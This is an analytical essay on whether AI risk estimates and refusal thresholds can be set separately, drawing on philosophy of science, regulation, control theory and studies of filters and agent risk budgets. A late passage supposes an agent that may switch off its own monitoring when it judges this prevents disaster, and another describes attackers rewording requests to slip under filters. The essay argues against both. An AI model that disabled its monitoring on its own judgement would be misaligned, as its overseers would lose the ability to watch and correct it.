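Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do. This is also the argument for giving the children's service and the security tool the same risk estimate.

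Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that a probability is 5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that the evidence for this hypothesis is incomplete too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Rudner's point seems right about how much work an estimate needs, but not about whether to shift the estimate up or down. If an error would do great harm, that justifies more work to find out whether the risk is really 5%, but it doesn't justify reporting 8%.

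Values are harder to keep out of an estimate that has to fit a fixed format. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, partly because of how they have to communicate results. The four probability ratings in Google's filters raise the same problem. If "low" ended at 10% and the evidence supported anything from 8% to 12%, whoever chose the rating would have to consider whether it would be worse to rate the probability too low or too high.

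### Choices inside a study

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values also enter before there is a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and checked their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different counts each time. In 1990 seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote.

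A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, and one who calls them all non-cancerous makes it look safer. Hiding which rats received dioxin would help if the borderline slides were spread evenly between the groups, but most came from rats on the two higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those rats' slides from other liver damage.

The researchers also had to decide whether very small doses of dioxin are harmless. With 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect a 1% increase in cancer, so its data couldn't show whether a safe dose exists. Countries that assumed one does allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the US.

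Douglas claims that when the evidence leaves real doubt, scientists should consider the consequences of each possible error. They can't leave this entirely to policymakers, who never see most of the choices scientists make. She still doesn't think that wanting a conclusion to be true is evidence for it.

### Can careful wording keep values out?

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid these choices by weakening their claims. They can report the results under each reading of the slides and each model of small doses, instead of choosing one. Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors. If scientists barely understand a quantity, they should say so. As they learn more, they can give its direction, then its rough size, then a range, and eventually probabilities. Betz defends the value free ideal because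 he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should choose a society's goals.

Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns, and that decision-makers don't need to worry about errors in claims that secure.

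Scientists can try to avoid value judgements by hedging their claims, but the hedged claims may not be much use. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that a policymaker can do little with the statement that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic", and that deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement. A study also involves too many choices for scientists to pass them all on to policymakers, since ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* offers a narrower rule, which supports hedging when a claim would otherwise depend on evaluative standards that are not widely shared.

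### Counting the same worry twice

AI developers face the rat-liver problem when they label training data. Suppose a company collects 1,000 questions about malware. Its labellers agree that 50 are harmful and 750 are harmless, but they can't decide about the other 200. A long investigation would show that 40 of those 200 are harmful, so the true rate of harmful questions is 9%. Suppose also that the estimator can't distinguish between the questions, so it gives them all the same score.

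| Rule for borderline questions | Estimated risk | Security tool (20% threshold) | Children's service (2% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label them all harmless | 5% | Answers | Refuses |
| Record a 20% chance of harm for each | 9% | Answers | Refuses |
| Label them all harmful | 25% | Refuses | Refuses |

The security tool's 20% threshold already treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Labelling every doubtful question harmful counts that concern twice. It raises the estimated risk from 9% to 25%, so the tool behaves as if its threshold were about 7% and a miss were 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, then at the true risk of 9%, the expected loss per question is 0.91 units for refusing and 0.36 for answering.

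The usual calibration check wouldn't detect this inflation. If the company labels its test questions by the same rule, 25% of them will count as harmful, as the estimator predicted. Dividing every estimate by the same number wouldn't fix the problem, because the rule inflates estimates most for subjects with many borderline questions.

Rudner's argument explains the problem well, since a labeller who can only write "harmful" or "harmless" has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Jeffrey's remedy, having labellers record probabilities, mostly solves it, because both services can then use the same data and add their own caution once, through the threshold. Douglas would point out that the labellers' 20% may be wrong, but if they had put it at 10% or 30%, the estimate would be 7% or 11%, and neither service would act differently. A service with a 10% threshold would act at 11% but not at 7%,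 so it has a reason to pay for more careful labelling.

Betz would report the risk as between 5% and 25%, depending on how one counts the borderline questions. That is enough to decide about the children's service, because the whole range is above its 2% threshold, but not about the security tool, whose threshold falls inside the range.

Recording probabilities doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as harm. Two labellers might agree about exactly what will happen if a chatbot explains how to get around an employer's monitoring software, but disagree about whether the outcome is harmful. Elliott describes a similar problem in research on well-being and poverty, where scientists can't measure either until they choose a definition that is partly moral.

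### Which choices can someone else change?

If a company discloses its rule for borderline cases and keeps each labeller's answers, anyone with access to those answers can recalculate the estimate under a different rule. Analysts can also disclose a statistical cut-off, a model of the effects of small doses or, if the labels are detailed enough, a definition of harm, and let others vary it.

Other choices can't be removed in this way. Someone has to decide which dangers to test for, what data to collect, which alternative assumptions to try and when to stop. A company can publish these decisions, and critics can object to them, but nobody can recalculate the result of a test the company never ran. Rudner thought objectivity depended on being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry, including those that scientists might have made differently. A risk estimate can realistically meet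 this standard, even if it can't realistically be free of values.

### How US regulators divided the work

US regulators have tried to separate estimating risks from deciding how to act on them since the 1980s. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessment turns incomplete research into a usable account of the risk. Under the report's distinction, management includes comparing regulatory strategies and analyzing their economic and social effects, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015). The EPA endorsed the distinction in 1984.

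According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the Red Book also recommended that agencies publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions, have outside scientists review them, and follow uniform guidelines. A uniform guideline can settle how to treat borderline slides before anyone knows which chemical will benefit. This makes the value judgement public and consistent but doesn't remove it. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) criticises scientists and policymakers for pretending that all consideration of consequences can be confined to risk management.

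Later reports brought the two sides closer together. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report, argued that the people affected by a risk should help frame the analysis as well as have a say in the decision. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the Red Book's concepts but placed them in a broader three-phase process, described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008). Officials and analysts first identify the options and the analysis needed to choose between them. Analysts then assess the risks and check that the assessment can distinguish between the options. Finally, officials compare the benefits of each option and decide.

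Under this process, an AI company choosing between a public release and a release to vetted users would ask for a risk estimate for each option before testing began. A single figure for the model wouldn't help it choose. Managers would have a say in what the analysts estimate, but that gives them no right to influence the results.

### Who should set thresholds for AI?

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put this question to experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

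| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to companies (0.79) for checking whether a system has exceeded a limit.

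Respondents agreed much less about what a threshold should do. They wanted companies to examine a system further before deployment if it exceeded a risk threshold (1.49), but their average rating for a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, was zero. The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should depend on the computing power used to train a model. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive than others of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

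These results reflect the preferences of a group of specialists and do not measure what the public would accept. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, who may favour panels that include people like them. The survey also did not include a question about whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI.

Jeffrey's example of the doctor and vet suggests a different approach: letting whoever uses the estimate choose the threshold. That works when the person choosing also bears the consequences. An adult who wants frank information about the risks of a legal drug can reasonably set their own level of caution. But users can't set the threshold for malware, because an attacker would choose the loosest setting and other people would suffer the damage.

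Deployers, the companies that build services on a model, are well placed to choose between a 2% and a 20% threshold for their own customers, because they know who those customers are and lose business if they refuse too many requests. Developers know more about what the model can do. But neither bears most of the harm that falls on outsiders, and developers also have a commercial reason to understate risk. Regulators can represent those outsiders, though they depend on companies for much of their information.

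The experts gave only modest support to public input (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. A lack of technical knowledge is a good reason not to ask people how likely an attack is, but a much weaker reason not to ask how much risk they would accept. Separating the estimate from the threshold makes it possible to ask only the second question.

For harms to outsiders, it would be sensible for a regulator to set an outer limit, with advice from a broad panel, and for deployers to choose stricter thresholds where their users need them. Experts in the survey were neutral about a similar idea, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. That version gave no role to academics, civil society or the people affected, which may be why a panel was more popular.

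A regulator that sets an outer limit also has to oversee how companies estimate risk. Suppose it requires services to refuse any malware question with a risk above 8%. The questions in the example have a true risk of 9%, but a company could keep answering them by labelling every borderline case harmless and reporting 5%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the labelling rule itself or have someone independent check the company's rule.

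## When must the estimate and the threshold be chosen together?

Choosing the estimate and the threshold separately can lead to worse decisions even when everyone involved is honest and competent. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as ships and power plants, has the most precise account of when separation doesn't make decisions worse.

### The separation principle

Suppose a ship is x metres off course, and its autopilot has only noisy position readings. A Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, combines the readings into a best estimate, x̂. If the autopilot then shifts the ship by u metres, the expected squared distance from the course is

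(x̂ + u)² + variance of the estimation error

Shifting the ship doesn't change the variance, so the autopilot should steer as if the estimate were exact. If the estimate is 10 metres, it should shift the ship by −10 metres, whether the typical error is 1 metre or 3. Engineers can therefore design the filter without knowing the price of fuel, and the steering rule without knowing how noisy the readings are.

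This result, the separation principle, holds if actions have linear effects, costs are quadratic (they grow with the square of each error and correction), noise follows a bell curve, and every decision draws on a shared memory of past observations. If there were rocks on one side of the course, the cost would no longer be quadratic, and the autopilot would have to stay farther from them when its estimate was less certain.

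The separation principle is harder to prove than it looks, because actions depend on observations, which depend on earlier actions. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early proofs often assumed, without checking, that actions don't affect the size of the estimation error.

In some systems, the estimate and the threshold must be chosen together because the action affects how good the next estimate can be. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a system in which a small action produces a faint reading. A controller that treats its estimate as exact does little when that estimate is near the target, so it also gets little new information. In some versions of this system, its advantage over a controller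 that ignores its readings never exceeds a fixed amount, however long it runs. The advantage keeps growing for a controller that occasionally takes a larger action to get a clearer reading.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that separation can fail even with linear effects, quadratic penalties and normally distributed noise, if the decision makers don't share what they have seen. In his problem, controller A sees a number exactly and can shift it, for a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. Controller B then sees the shifted number with noise added, and can shift the number again without penalty. The square of the final number is added to the total penalty.

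*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives figures for a case where the starting number has a standard deviation of 500, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01. If A removes the whole number, the average cost is 0.0001 × 250,000 = 25. If A does nothing and B subtracts its noisy reading, the average cost is about 1, and no linear strategy does much better.

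A nonlinear strategy has a cost of only about 0.0009. A moves the number to the nearest of a set of points 9.92 apart, and B rounds its reading to the nearest point. The noise is rarely large enough to push the reading closer to a different point, so B usually recovers the shifted number exactly. A's shift therefore conveys information to B as well as correcting the number. B's estimator makes sense only with A's rule. If B rounded while A did nothing, the cost would rise to about 9.

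Shared memory would remove the problem, because B could calculate the number and cancel it without penalty. Nobody has found a formula for the best strategy when memory is not shared, according to *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026).

AI developers create a similar structure when they chain safeguards that don't share their scores. Suppose one filter blocks every request it scores above 20%, and another model estimates the risk of the requests that get through. If an operator lowers the filter's threshold to 5%, the requests that get through are safer, so the model's estimates become too high. Giving the model the filter's scores would largely fix this.

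### When the threshold changes behaviour

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

Their coin-flip example shows what happens when the predictor retrains on the results. In a loan version, a group's default rate might be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. If the bank forecasts 70%, 74% default. If it then forecasts 74%, 74.8% default. The forecasts settle at 75%, which is accurate, but only 70% would have defaulted if the bank had forecast 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that predictors can shape outcomes while their predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the truth.

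Choosing the forecast by its eventual accuracy can be worse. In this example, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, because it raises the default rate to about 77% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Bengio's consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this kind of incentive.

A filter's threshold can have a similar effect. Suppose a service receives 900 ordinary-looking requests, 3% of them harmful, and 100 suspicious ones, half of them harmful. With a threshold of 5%, it blocks the suspicious ones. If the senders of 40 of the 50 harmful suspicious requests then reword them to look ordinary, 67 of the 940 ordinary-looking requests are harmful, or about 7%. A retrained estimator would put every ordinary-looking request above the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the service would block neither group, so nobody would need to reword anything and the 3% estimate for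 ordinary-looking requests would still be correct.

The usual response is to retrain the model regularly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data; otherwise, it may never settle.

A better remedy, where it applies, is to estimate the outcome under each possible decision. A school might estimate that a pupil has a 40% chance of graduating without tutoring and a 70% chance with it. A single forecast of 40% would look wrong if it led the school to provide tutoring that worked. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) proves that one such predictor can support near-optimal decisions for many different goals. But the paper's training method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, and its model excludes people who change how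 their own case looks, such as attackers who reword requests. Against such attackers, a company has to test the estimator and the threshold together, and retest them when it changes either.

### When blocked cases reveal nothing

When a service blocks a request, its operators never find out what would have happened if it had answered. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a judge must release a defendant before anyone can learn whether they would return to court.

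Suppose an estimator assigns a 30% risk to a kind of request that is harmful 2% of the time. The security tool, with its 20% threshold, blocks all of these requests and so gets no evidence of the error. If the estimator had instead rated a harmful kind of request below the threshold, the tool would have answered, and any visible harm would have exposed the error. Excessive caution therefore tends to last longer than excessive leniency. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a lender's model can get stuck in the same way, because it never receives data on whether the people it rejects would have repaid. Retraining can make the problem worse. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud systems that count blocked accounts as fraudulent when training later models, so old false alarms become training data.

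D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company with this problem. The company could check the AI system's judgement where the system was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient. Suppose the system would approve 600 applicants, and the officers had approved 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 100, so no one knows how many of those would have defaulted. The default rate among the system's approvals could be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

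If a service blocks requests scored above 5% and wants to raise that threshold to 20%, it has no outcomes for the requests the change would let through. This weakens one of the main benefits of separation, which is that a company can change the threshold without changing the estimator.

Random checks are the basic remedy, and the information they provide can justify answering a request whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Suppose the 30% estimate reflects an even chance that the true rate is 2% or 58%. For the security tool, answering has an expected loss of 1.2 units and refusing 0.7, so answering 20 such requests as a test adds about 10 units of expected loss. If the true rate turns out to be 2%, answering the remaining 980 requests instead of refusing them saves 0.9 units each. Since there is an even chance of this, the expected saving is about 440 units. *Dual Effect and Certainty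 Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) makes the general point that acting on the estimate alone ignores the value of the information an action produces.

A company can't run this test when one mistake could be catastrophic, but it can have specialists judge the blocked requests instead. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments in a similar way for patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. Expert guesses can be wrong, but they cover requests whose outcomes the company can't observe because it blocked them.

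### When a case can be investigated

Two requests with the same risk may deserve different treatment if a service can easily find out more about one of them. Suppose the security tool estimates a 10% risk for both. Answering has an expected loss of 0.4 units and refusing 0.9, so the tool answers both under the threshold rule. But for one request, the tool can check whether the user owns the server, which adds a loss of 0.1 units. If the check always removed the uncertainty, the total expected loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

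An imperfect check can still be worth making. If it flags 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the tool refuses whatever it flags, the expected loss is

0.1 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.17

plus the cost of the check. The information is therefore worth 0.23 units, and the tool should pay for any check that costs less than that. For the other request, where no check would help, it should simply answer.

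A 10% estimate could mean that every question of a certain kind comes from an attacker 10% of the time, or that one question in ten comes only from attackers and the rest never do. In the first case the tool would need to know more about the user, while in the second a closer reading of the question could help. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows how to tell such cases apart using several independent labels for each item. If two random users send the same question, both will be attackers 1% of the time when the risk is spread evenly, but 10% of the time when it is concentrated in certain questions. The main limitation is that many datasets have only one label per item.

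### When small risks accumulate

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 0.01% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Each of these actions would pass a 0.1% threshold, but to keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per action would have to average about one in a million.

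*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't require strict independence. It applies whenever the risk at each safety-critical opportunity stays above some minimum, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. But if a shared cause makes the 10,000 actions all fail together or not at all, the chance of any harm is only 0.01%. If they do fail, 10,000 harms happen at once. The expected number of harms is one whether the failures are independent or all happen together, so a company needs to know how failures are linked as well as how likely each one is.

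The best remedy is a budget for total risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate 50 purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to put at most $250,000 at risk. When a price alert prompts them all to buy, every order passes its individual check, and the amount at risk averages 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it reaches 48 times the limit, or $12 million. A shared budget, which deducts each order's likely unrecoverable loss before approving it, keeps the company within its limit in all 300 runs. It allows all the routine orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the orders the alert prompts. Stopping the agents once losses reach the limit works less well, because the orders have already gone out.

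Such a budget can still fail if the amount deducted for each action assumes that linked losses are independent. It also misses harms that arise only from a combination of actions. Copying a customer list to a folder may be harmless, and so may making an empty folder public, but doing both with the same folder leaks the list. The estimator therefore has to consider the sequence as well as the next step. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a system that estimates the risk of extreme outcomes over a workflow and checks it against the remaining budget at each step. If a step would exceed the budget, the system goes back and tries a different action.

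### When a probability is too low to test

A company that needs a risk below one in a million per action will struggle to show that its system meets that limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For the company to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, this chance must be at most 5% when p is one in a million, which takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the company would need about 4.7 million in total. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when attackers keep changing their methods.

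*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tests needed by estimating the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. It then projects how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. In its formula, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of that probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.001% chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.01% chance. That tenfold increase shrank the logarithm by a fifth. Two more would each do the same, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a chance of about 0.28%.

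Across the tests of the worst query, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. These forecasts can warn a company that a rare failure is likely to appear after release, but they are too rough to show that a risk is just under one in a million.

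For very low limits, a company can instead combine safeguards that it can test separately. Showing that one safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials. Two such safeguards together would fail less than once in a million attempts if their failures were independent. As with stacked classifiers, a shared weakness would raise that rate. When the company can't rule out a shared weakness, it should limit the damage a failure could do, for example by restricting access, so that a higher failure rate is tolerable.

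### Which failures need joint design?

The estimate and the threshold must be chosen together when moving the threshold changes the correct estimate or the evidence anyone can collect about it. Otherwise, separate teams can choose them if they exchange more than a single probability.

| Problem | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People disguise their requests to get under the threshold | Joint design, with repeated testing |
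| The decision affects the outcome but not how the case looks | A richer estimate: the risk under each possible decision |
| Blocked cases have no known outcomes | Joint design, because the threshold determines which data the estimator gets |
| Some cases can be investigated further | A richer estimate: what each check would reveal and cost |
| Small risks accumulate | A richer estimate of how failures are linked, and a limit updated after each action |
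| The acceptable risk is too low to test | Joint design of the limit, the tests and the safeguards |

### Rules that ignore the estimate

Some rules are supposed to hold whatever the estimated risk, such as a rule that a chatbot must never help anyone build a biological weapon. In the cost formula, such a rule looks like a threshold of zero, which implies that a miss is infinitely worse than a false alarm. A threshold of zero would make the chatbot refuse every question about bacteria, since each has some tiny chance of helping a weapon-maker, so in practice someone has to set the threshold above zero. The best argument for treating absolute rules as very low thresholds is that calling a rule absolute can hide where its threshold is. Cost-based thresholds also make it possible to choose between two rules when they conflict.

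The best argument against letting an agent act on its own risk estimates is that they can be manipulated. Suppose an agent is allowed to switch off its own monitoring if it calculates that this would prevent a disaster. If a genuine case arises once in a million tasks, and a trick or a mistake produces an equally convincing false one once in 10,000, the agent will be wrong about 99% of the times it acts. A well-calibrated agent would allow for this, but nobody can easily test calibration on cases that rare. A flat prohibition would prevent the many false alarms from switching off monitoring, but it would also stop the agent from acting in the occasional genuine case.

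A threshold based on expected harm is also open to a moral objection, because it would permit an agent to help with one attack if that prevented two others. Someone who thinks helping with an attack is wrong in itself would reject such a threshold even if the estimates were perfect.

An absolute rule still needs an estimate of whether a case falls under it. If there is a 0.5% chance that a question about growing bacteria is part of a weapons project, an AI company has to decide whether that is enough to refuse. The rule can still be absolute in the sense that once the company has set this threshold, no promised benefit can raise it. This rules out arguments that a particular violation would be worth it, but the company can still improve its estimates of which requests are violations.
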